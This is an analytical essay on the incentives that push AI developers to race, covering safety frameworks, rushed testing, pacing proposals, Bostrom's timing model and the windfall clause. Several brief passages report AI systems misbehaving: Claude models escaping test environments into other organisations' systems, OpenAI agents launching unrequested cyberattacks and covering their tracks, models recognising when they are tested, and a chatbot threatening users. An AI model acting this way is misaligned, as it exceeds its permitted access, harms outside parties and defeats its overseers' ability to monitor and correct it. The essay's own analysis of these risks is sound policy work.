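| OpenAI | Shares in a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit | A foundation controls the board and may receive more shares |
| Anthropic | Shares in a public benefit corporation | A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet also earns money from advertising, video and cloud computing |
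| xAI | Shares in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites |

Some investors own stakes in more than one competitor. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed later that year to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If an Anthropic victory moved $1 trillion of value from Alphabet to Anthropic, a 14 percent stake would give Alphabet $140 billion of it back. The gap between the payoffs from winning and losing is therefore smaller for large investors than for founders and staff, who usually have most of their wealth in one company.

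Staff who earn shares in a developer can also lose money by raising concerns about safety. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the practice, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares away.

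### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful developer that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In the race models, this would remove the danger of two teams cutting corners to beat each other near the end.

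OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, but it left the details to case-by-case agreements and decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. So far it has kept competing. Keeping the promise would also cost more now, because OpenAI's shareholders would give up uncapped gains unless the rival gave them a stake in return.

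More recent promises tend to do the opposite, letting a rival's behaviour excuse a developer from being careful. They appear in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models and which safeguards it will use as the models become more dangerous. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these measures are voluntary.

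Anthropic's framework shows how such a clause can grow:

- In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. It imagined loosening this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.
- In October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.
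- In February 2026, it dropped the promise to stop on its own. It now separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which says it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

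These clauses rest on the assumption in Tan's model that a rival will go ahead anyway, so holding back protects nobody. Acting on that assumption can be reasonable for one company but dangerous when several do it. If a first developer's careless release creates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and four others then each add 1 percent because that seems small by comparison, the total risk is almost 9 percent.

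Such a clause could also discourage the first careless release, just as the threat of a race sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But this works only if the careless developer wants to avoid the response, and a developer that is already behind or doubts the danger may not.

### Faster releases and delayed ones

The clearest reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. According to the Washington Post, employees said the company squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The company announced the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

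In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, and a short test can still be a good one, but automated tests mostly find the problems that someone thought to test for.

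Other developers published their safety results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly.

More time for testing would be useful because models are getting harder to test. Bengio and colleagues note that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, so a developer can miss a dangerous capability. Tests also became a source of danger in 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

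Developers have also held models back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI postponed a downloadable model in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all.

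Anthropic delayed a release in 2022 and may have missed the chance to take the position that ChatGPT later gained. In the strictest winner-take-all models, a developer would hardly ever give up such a lead. But a delayed release slows the race only if development slows too. A company that keeps a strong model to itself can still use it to build the next one, and its rivals then know less about how far ahead it is. A limited release can also be good business if the first customers are large companies that pay well.

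### From "I would prefer that" to a call for pacing

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

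Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, was just as pessimistic. In Quartz's summary, he argued that the prize is so tempting that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow down. He also argued that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on.

By September Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, gives Amodei's two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the design of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks without being asked to and covered their tracks. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet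 within six to twelve months.

His plan had three steps, but *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that only the first was a commitment by Anthropic. The company would give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in its offices. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model they make secret racing less tempting, because a company that cheats can't build as large a lead before its rival responds.

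Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the call almost at once. Hassabis soon joined them, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

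Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to go public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown can favour the leader. With Gan's central value for the sensitivity to speed, a lab six months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 44 percent of the time. If all three worked at half speed, the same technical lead would last a year, and the leader's chance of winning would rise to 55 percent. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to support pacing, but this does not explain why its rivals agreed.

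### What the White House signed, and what it ruled out

The companies' next joint step was an accord that set four layers of control but did not limit speed. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee all three. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text, in which the signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties, and Rugaber and colleagues report that some signatories were already doing part of what they promised.

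A common rule would need an enforcer, and the US government declined that role. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth. He described a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no "second place". A week earlier, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but he saw no reason to go much further while America was leading.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken towards them on its own. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender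 human control.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. If he is right, developers could keep racing while staying within the limit.

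A company gives up little by publicly supporting a common limit while no such limit exists. The statements are consistent with the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms race but sincerely want a rule that would stop all of them. They are equally consistent with companies wanting to look responsible or to shape a law they expect anyway. Halting a rollout is stronger evidence of sincerity because it costs the company money.

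### Other reasons to hurry

A developer might move fast mainly to earn revenue this year, with little thought of a share of the distant future. Customers compare models every few weeks, and a company with the second-best programming assistant loses sales now. That motive could explain hurried launches, but it explains less well why companies use so much computing power for research. According to figures Gan cites, serving paying customers accounts for well under half of Anthropic's computing spending. Part of the rest goes into next year's products, so the two motives overlap.

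Investors also add pressure. Building advanced AI costs far more than developers have earned, so they have to keep raising money, which is harder for a company that seems to be falling behind. A bigger expected prize makes investors more willing to invest but less patient. The threat to halve OpenAI's funding round shows that investors can directly influence a company's structure. There is no similar public evidence that they have asked for weaker safety tests.

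Personal wealth can't be the whole explanation. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, yet the company moved quickly under him. Power, fame and the chance to be the person who builds AGI are also part of the prize, and no profit cap would limit them.

Many developers say that someone careful should lead. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, this belief raises enmity, because a developer that distrusts its rivals thinks it has more to lose if they win. A smaller financial prize would not remove that motive. The belief also justifies what a profit-seeking company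 would do, so a developer's behaviour reveals its real motive only when caution would cost it money.

Rivalry with China is the reason American politicians give most often for moving quickly. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite share its makers' goals. But fear of China does not explain why American companies race against one another. If beating China were all that mattered, OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason to pool their research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September although China had not stopped, so he no longer regarded Chinese competition as a decisive objection to slowing down.

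### Whether there is a race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race with China is largely an illusion. Competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, and a leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on answers from a leader's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

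The value of reaching AGI first depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If AGI brought its only owner $1 trillion a year, a four-month lead would be worth about $330 billion. A permanent lead would be worth about $33 trillion at a discount rate of 3 percent, or a hundred times as much.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have kept theirs in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson also accept that self-improving AI could give the leader a lasting advantage if each improvement made the next much easier, though they doubt it would. They wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei thought self-improvement was speeding up progress sharply, which makes this exception more important. But a rival a few months behind could start improving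 its own AI in the same way, so the lead might still not last.

Countries that mistakenly believe they are in a race can start one. If each takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent, both will invest more, which gives each better evidence that the race is real.

### Separating the causes

The best way to test whether potential profits make developers rush would be to change those profits and nothing else. The closest documented case is the end of OpenAI's profit cap, but it provides little evidence. The reports of shortened testing date from 2024 and early 2025, when the cap was still in force, so its removal can't have caused them. But the cap may not have influenced anyone's decisions even then, because OpenAI was making losses and the limit was a distant one. Competition, the models and the company's leadership also changed over the same period.

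Comparing companies suggests that the presence of competitors matters more than the exact form of the reward. Google DeepMind's owners have a much more diluted stake in AGI than Anthropic's, and OpenAI's investors still had capped returns in early 2025. Yet Google and OpenAI added clauses about rivals to their frameworks within about two months of each other, and Anthropic already had one. This evidence is weak because there are only four companies, and they all watch and hire from one another.

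Documents written for colleagues are better evidence of motive than public statements. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine ahead of Google. Within days, Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to another. The New York Times obtained an email from the following month in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

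Schillace was describing a large prize gap and a high sensitivity to speed, and he reached the conclusion the models predict. But he was writing about products rather than AGI, and the prize in search turned out to be small. By the end of 2023, Bing's share of global searches had risen by less than one percentage point.

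## What a promised share of the future would reward

Schillace believed that a few weeks could decide which company wins a market. A few weeks matter much less to everyone else, because they get the product either way. If a rival would have built AGI soon after the winner did, the winner's contribution is only the earlier date, plus or minus any difference in safety and quality.

### The value of six months

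Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the world on the day it arrives, the closest rival is six months behind and the discount rate is 3 percent a year. The same AGI arriving six months later is worth about 98.5 today, so the winner's lead is worth about 1.5. If a disaster would destroy the whole 100, each added percentage point of risk lowers the expected value by 1. A winner that got its lead by adding two points of risk has left the world slightly worse off than if the rival had finished first. A disaster would probably also destroy things people already have. If those were worth 400, an extra 0.3 points of risk would cancel the gain from the earlier date.

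Safety can easily matter more than timing. Suppose the winner's AGI carries a 5 percent risk of losing the 100, and the rival's would have carried 10 percent. The winner contributes about 6.3, mostly by being safer. If the rival's risk would have been 3 percent, the winner contributes −0.6, because the world would have been better off waiting for the rival. A prize for finishing first pays the winner the same amount in both cases.

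A promised share could also pay far more than the contribution is worth. If AGI is worth 100 and the six months are worth 1.5, a tenth of AGI's value would be 10, nearly seven times the value of the six months. Even the 2.2 percent that Nordhaus estimated for ordinary innovators would be 2.2, which is still more than 1.5.

*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a general version of the argument. Each firm in the model can choose any probability distribution for its discovery date, as long as it pays for it, so the result doesn't depend on one particular kind of research. By any given date, a competing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as would be best for the firms as a group.

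One objection is that the rival is only six months behind because it wanted the prize too. If nobody could expect a reward, AGI might come twenty years later and be worth only 55 today. The developers together would then have contributed 45, minus whatever twenty more years of safety research would have been worth. This is a good reason to pay AI developers as a group, but it doesn't justify paying the first one vastly more than the second.

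A share of the future would also include many things that no developer invented, such as land, minerals and other galaxies, which the winner would merely reach first. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a rule that gives property to whoever takes it first is clear and makes disputes cheaper to settle. But if two people race to claim the same land, the slower one's effort is wasted. The rule is still worthwhile if the benefit of having an owner exceeds the losses from the competition.

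Settlers in the Oklahoma land rushes competed in this way. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses data on more than 73,000 homestead claims and finds that people raced faster when the land was better, which used up part of what they stood to gain without making the land more fertile.

### Making the winner pay the losers

In 1982, the economist Dale Mortensen proposed a rule that would remove business stealing from a race. The winner would compensate each loser for the value of its remaining chance of winning when the race ends, minus the research costs it would still have had to pay.

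Mortensen had already applied the idea to partnerships. In *The Matching Process as a Noncooperative Bargaining Game* (1982), he recalls that a couple or a pair of business partners maximise their joint wealth if whoever leaves for someone better compensates the other for the loss. The economist Rasmusen credits him with the more general point that efficiency usually requires taxing or subsidising actions that change other people's opportunities.

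*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) works out the payments for two labs that pay for research as they go. If the discovery is scaled to be worth 100, staying in the race is worth about 31.5 to each lab when both work at the pace that is best for them as a group. When one lab makes the discovery, the two together gain 100 but give up two chances worth 63 in total, for a joint gain of 37. A winner that kept everything would gain 68.5, because it would ignore its rival's lost chance. If it has to pay the rival 31.5, it also gains 37, so it no longer has a reason to spend more on speed than the speed is worth to both labs together.

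The loser has no reason to fear losing either, since it receives exactly what staying in the race was worth. Under winner-take-all, each lab works about twice as hard as is best for the pair, and the race lasts three years on average, compared with almost six with compensation. At the start, each lab also expects to earn 31.5 with compensation instead of 27.8, so both would agree to the rule before the race began.

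Paying the loser too much creates the opposite problem. When the loser can copy the discovery immediately and earn as much as the winner, each lab waits for the other to do the expensive work. In Doraszelski's example, the labs then work at little more than half the best pace.

Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, reaches a similar result for firms that don't know whether a breakthrough is possible and could spend their time on ordinary business instead. They do the right amount of research only if a breakthrough leaves the losers exactly as well off as their ordinary business would have. This condition doesn't depend on how much the winner receives. Suppose a drug company earns $10 million a year from an existing drug, and a rival's better drug would cut that to $6 million. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the rival should pay the company $80 million. A regulator could enforce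 such payments, which Wu calls "participation trophies", without knowing when the research began or how hard anyone had worked.

At best, the rule would make competing AGI labs behave like a single company, which would still ignore the risk to everyone else, as under Gan's common rule. A winner that caused a catastrophe could not compensate anybody. The rule might also attract new labs hoping to be paid for losing, which can't happen in Doraszelski's example because the number of labs is fixed.

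### How much risk an earlier date is worth

The value of 1.5 for six months comes from a discount rate of 3 percent. People with different moral views would put it much higher or lower.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for each second we delay settling the galaxies around us. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. (Existential risks are those that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.) If the future lasts a billion years, starting six months sooner justifies an added existential risk of at most one in two billion.

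That calculation includes people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Most people alive now will be dead in a few decades, so a long delay would deprive them of everything AGI could offer. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first.

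Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this balance. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

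(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

But the winner of a close race doesn't choose between now and never. If it holds back, AGI arrives six months later. During those six months, only about 1.2 percent of people would die at the average rate in Bostrom's model, so the model justifies only about 1.2 points of extra risk to avoid the wait. The table compares the views, assuming that the later AGI would be perfectly safe:

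| Whose benefits count | Added risk that six months would justify |
|---|---|
| Society, with a 3 percent discount rate | 1.5 points |
| All possible future people, with no discounting and a future of a billion years | 0.00000005 points |
| People alive now, with 40 years left on average | 1.2 points |
| A person with five years left | 9.5 points |

If life after AGI were also twice as good, and people discounted the future at 3 percent, the figure for people alive now would rise to almost 2 points. Concern for people alive today is therefore a strong reason to build AGI eventually, but a weak reason to accept much more danger to beat a rival by a few months. As Bostrom points out, the old and the seriously ill have more reason to hurry. People whose lives are bad now do too.

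Longer waits can also be worthwhile for people alive today. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, when the risk would be about 3 percent. If the risk falls by only 2 percent of its level each year, waiting saves fewer people than die in the meantime, so launching immediately is better.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. In many versions of his model, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A winner-take-all race gives developers the opposite incentive, because a pause is most likely to lose them the prize in the last months before deployment. Bostrom puts the leading developers' leads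 at a few months, so the leader has little time to pause without being overtaken.

The mathematical statistician Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis also leaves out the value of future generations. People alive now may care a great deal about those generations, so even a policy based only on present people's wishes might accept less risk than is optimal in the model.

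### A fortune or a galaxy

How much more a developer would value a vast prize than an ordinary fortune depends on the developer's preferences. Bostrom observed in 2003 that money adds less and less to well-being once people have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money.

Suppose a founder's satisfaction from a fortune of *w* dollars is

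*w* / (*w* + 10 million)

Suppose a billion dollars would give a founder 99 percent of the satisfaction she could ever get from money, and a trillion would give her 99.999 percent. She would have a trillion if she won the AGI race, a billion if she lost safely and nothing after a disaster. Her enmity, as defined in *Racing to the precipice*, would be about 0.01. In the two-team example with *μ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two such founders would take full precautions. If both founders instead valued every dollar equally, each would have an enmity of 0.999, and the risk of disaster would be about 50 percent.

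The first kind of founder would hardly work any harder if the winner's prize rose from a trillion dollars to a share of the galaxy. As long as AI companies can make people very rich, she already has almost all the motivation that money can provide.

She might change her mind if she expected new things to spend the money on. Bostrom suggests that advanced technology could turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and people might never have enough of either. A billion dollars might then seem small. But she would also lose far more by dying in a disaster, and if AGI made long life cheap for everyone, she wouldn't need to win the race to get it.

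Organisations may value resources almost without limit even when no individual in them does. A pension fund with a thousandth of its assets in an AI company has little reason to value the second trillion less than the first, because the money is spread over many savers. Governments often care about power relative to other countries, so they may see a rival's gain as their own loss. Growth doesn't satisfy this desire for relative power, because only one country can be the strongest.

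Some people also want resources for a cause. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy lives could use every additional galaxy. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that such a person should be extremely careful, since a disaster would destroy everything the cause could achieve. But this depends on what she thinks of her rivals. If she believes a rival would use the future 90 percent as well as she would, her enmity is 0.1. At 10 percent, it rises to 0.9, and she may run a large risk to stop the rival from winning.

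A promised share of the future would do little to attract people who only want to be rich. It would appeal most to people who want unlimited wealth or power, and to those who don't trust anyone else with it. It would also attract people who underestimate the danger, because they expect to live to collect their share. Nobody has measured how much AI developers value a second trillion dollars, so any estimate of how strong this selection would be is a guess.

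### Paying for work already done

Once AGI exists, no reward can change how quickly or carefully its developers built it. Giving the winner a large share of the future would only move resources from everyone else to the winner. People alive then could reasonably ask why they should give up those resources.

The usual reason given for keeping such a promise is that nobody would believe the next one if it were broken. If a government cancelled a patent as soon as a company had developed the drug, patients who needed that drug would get it cheaply, but companies would stop developing new ones. Suppose honouring a promise costs the rest of society 50, future inventions are worth 1,000 in total, and breaking the promise would discourage a tenth of them, worth 100. Society would lose more by breaking the promise than it saved, so it does better to pay.

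This argument may be much weaker after AGI. If AI systems did nearly all the research, the inventions that still depended on the hope of reward might be worth only 100. Breaking the promise would then cost 10 and save 50.

Cash prizes that governments could offer in place of patents raise a similar problem. Abramowicz's *Perfecting Patent Prizes* argues that no single formula can determine their size, and proposes an agency that would distribute a fund. Prizes decided after an invention is made can still encourage inventors if nobody can predict a bias in how the agency will award them. With AGI, a bias toward small awards would be easy to predict, because everyone except the winner would gain from a smaller award and there might never be another race like it.

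There are other reasons to keep the promise. AI developers rely on the same protection of property as everyone else, so a government that cancelled their shares could make people fear for their homes and savings. Countries would also still need to trust one another's commitments after AGI. These are strong reasons against confiscation but weaker ones against taxing very large profits, because investors know that governments have always been able to change taxes.

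How much other people lose if the promise is kept depends on how much people want. If a modest part of AGI's output could satisfy everyone, the winner could have most of the rest without making anyone else noticeably poorer, but the promise of such a large prize would also have done little to motivate the winner. If people's wants have no limit, the prize is a powerful incentive, but every galaxy given to the winner deprives other people of something they want.

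A developer that expects to lose most of its winnings to later taxes has less reason to race for them. It may still race for the profits it can make before the rules change, or for enough power to prevent the change. A winner that controlled a superintelligence might be able to keep its share whatever anyone had promised. The incentive to race would then come from the power AGI gives, and governments could not remove it just by announcing that they would not pay.

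### A prize that only survivors can collect

The best argument for a huge prize is that the winner can enjoy it only if the world survives. A developer with a valuable claim on the next thousand years has a great deal to lose in a catastrophe. For the same reason, Ord doubts that competing companies would give up nearly all safety.

Suppose three evenly matched labs compete for a prize of 900, so each can expect 300. An extra percentage point of disaster risk costs each lab 3. With Gan's central value for sensitivity to speed, a one-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.7 points, which is worth about 15. A lab would therefore accept almost 5 points of extra risk to gain a month. For society, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, getting AGI a month sooner justifies only about a quarter of a point of extra risk.

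Raising the prize to 9,000 would not change this, for the same reason as in Gan's model. But if each lab received 300 no matter who won, it would have just as much to lose in a disaster and nothing to gain from a head start. So developers can have a large stake in survival without a large reward for finishing first.

Paying developers late may help. A founder who could sell her shares for $10 billion on launch day would profit even if the AGI caused a disaster two years later, as long as she survived it. If she had to wait ten years to sell, she would have a reason to care about what happened in those years. The delay makes less difference for a disaster that kills everyone, because money she had already received would be worthless too.

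A large prize may also help careful developers raise money. Without the prize, only careless companies with rich owners might be able to stay in the race. Paying a careful developer well could be worthwhile if that developer replaced one whose AGI would have carried twice the risk, as in the example where the winner contributed 6.3.

Careless developers can use the same prospect to raise money, though. Suppose a careful lab has a 30 percent chance of winning, and its AGI would carry a 5 percent risk of disaster. A careless lab has a 40 percent chance of winning, and its AGI would carry a 20 percent risk. An investor who cares only about profit would expect 28.5 percent of the prize from the careful lab and 32 percent from the careless one, and so would choose the careless lab whatever the prize's size. If caution lowered the careful lab's chance of winning only to 35 percent, the same investor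 would choose the careful lab.

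## Proposals to share, cap or condition the prize

If the prize for finishing first rewards speed over safety, its terms could be changed before anyone wins it. The most detailed proposal is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Other proposals would pay the runner-up, limit what the winner can keep, or make the winner pay for unsafe deployment.

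### The windfall clause

The promise takes effect when a company's yearly profit passes a certain share of world output. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, illustrate it with brackets like those of an income tax:

| Part of the yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
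| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equaled 2 percent of world output would give away 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. If its profit equaled 10 percent of world output, it would give away 18 percent of its profit. Because of the lower brackets, that share could never exceed 47 percent. When the proposal appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. The small payments in that bracket would get a company used to paying and help show a court that it had meant to be bound.

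The money would go to humanity broadly, and especially to people harmed by AI, such as those who lose their jobs to it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to divide it among countries. The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, an organisation that receives and spends the money. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes, American courts should treat the promise as binding.

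Company directors must act in their shareholders' interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow only reasonable donations. The courts use the tax deduction limit for corporate donations, 10 percent of income, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the windfall clause by its expected cost when it is signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later brought him over $5.3 billion.

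In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and promises to pay out $488 billion a year if it does. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the promise costs about $650 million in present value, not far above the largest corporate donations of the time. If the same payments had a 20 percent chance of starting in five years, the cost would be about $576 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because the argument weakens as AGI gets closer.

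A company might still sign to avoid something worse. In 1946, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb offered the colonial government money for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

### What the promise does to a race

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that it could also make a race safer. They added it to the model in *Racing to the precipice*, in which teams give up safety to finish first. The winner now gives away a share *τ* (tau) of the prize, and *w* measures how much the teams dislike where the money goes. If *w* is 0, a team values the donation as much as keeping the money. If *w* is 1, the donation is worth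 nothing to it. When the winner's AI works safely, the payoffs are

winner: 1 − *τw*

loser: (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *w*)

The difference between them is (1 − *τ*) × *e*. Dividing this by the winner's payoff gives the teams' new enmity:

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*)

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and enmity 1 pledge half the prize (*τ* = 0.5) to causes they like fairly well (*w* = 0.2), the winner gets 0.9 and the loser 0.4, so enmity falls to 0.56. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent. If everyone knows everyone's capability, it falls only from 67 to about 45 percent, because the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.1 ahead, for example, raises its safety level from 0.1 to 0.18.

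The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would reduce the risk much less. A winner whose profit equals 2 percent of world output would give away only a tenth of that profit, which would lower the risk from 50 percent to 46 percent.

The effect also depends on *w*. If *w* is 1, enmity doesn't change, however much the teams pledge. A company that cared only about its own profit would be close to this case, since paying for malaria prevention abroad brings it no income. Its founders and staff may care more. The company would value the donations more if it could influence how the distributor spends them, but the clause is partly meant to limit that kind of influence.

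Firms have a reason to join if the added safety is worth more to them than the money they give up. In the example without information, the clause raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.585, and both gain from it as long as *w* is below about 0.72. If the teams pledge the whole prize, Bova and colleagues find that they gain whenever

*w* ≤ 1 − (expected payoff without the clause)

This limit is 0.75 in the example, or 0.83 if the teams expect to learn each other's capabilities during the race. Teams are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they expect to get less from it.

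Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody risks being the only one to give money away. That condition may be unnecessary in this example. If only one team signs, its rival can expect to benefit from the donations after losing, so it becomes more careful, and the signatory can then be more careful too. Under the model's payoffs, the risk falls from 50 to 34 percent. Whatever the other does, each team does better by signing, although if only one signs, the other gains more.

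This works only if the rival values the donations. A government that expected nothing from the fund would race as before. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than firms to future research. O'Keefe and colleagues think taxes may be more legitimate and harder to avoid than a private promise. But taxing the windfall would do even less to calm a race between countries, because most of the money would go to citizens of the country that collected it. A fund that paid people everywhere would give other countries some reason to mind less if an American company won.

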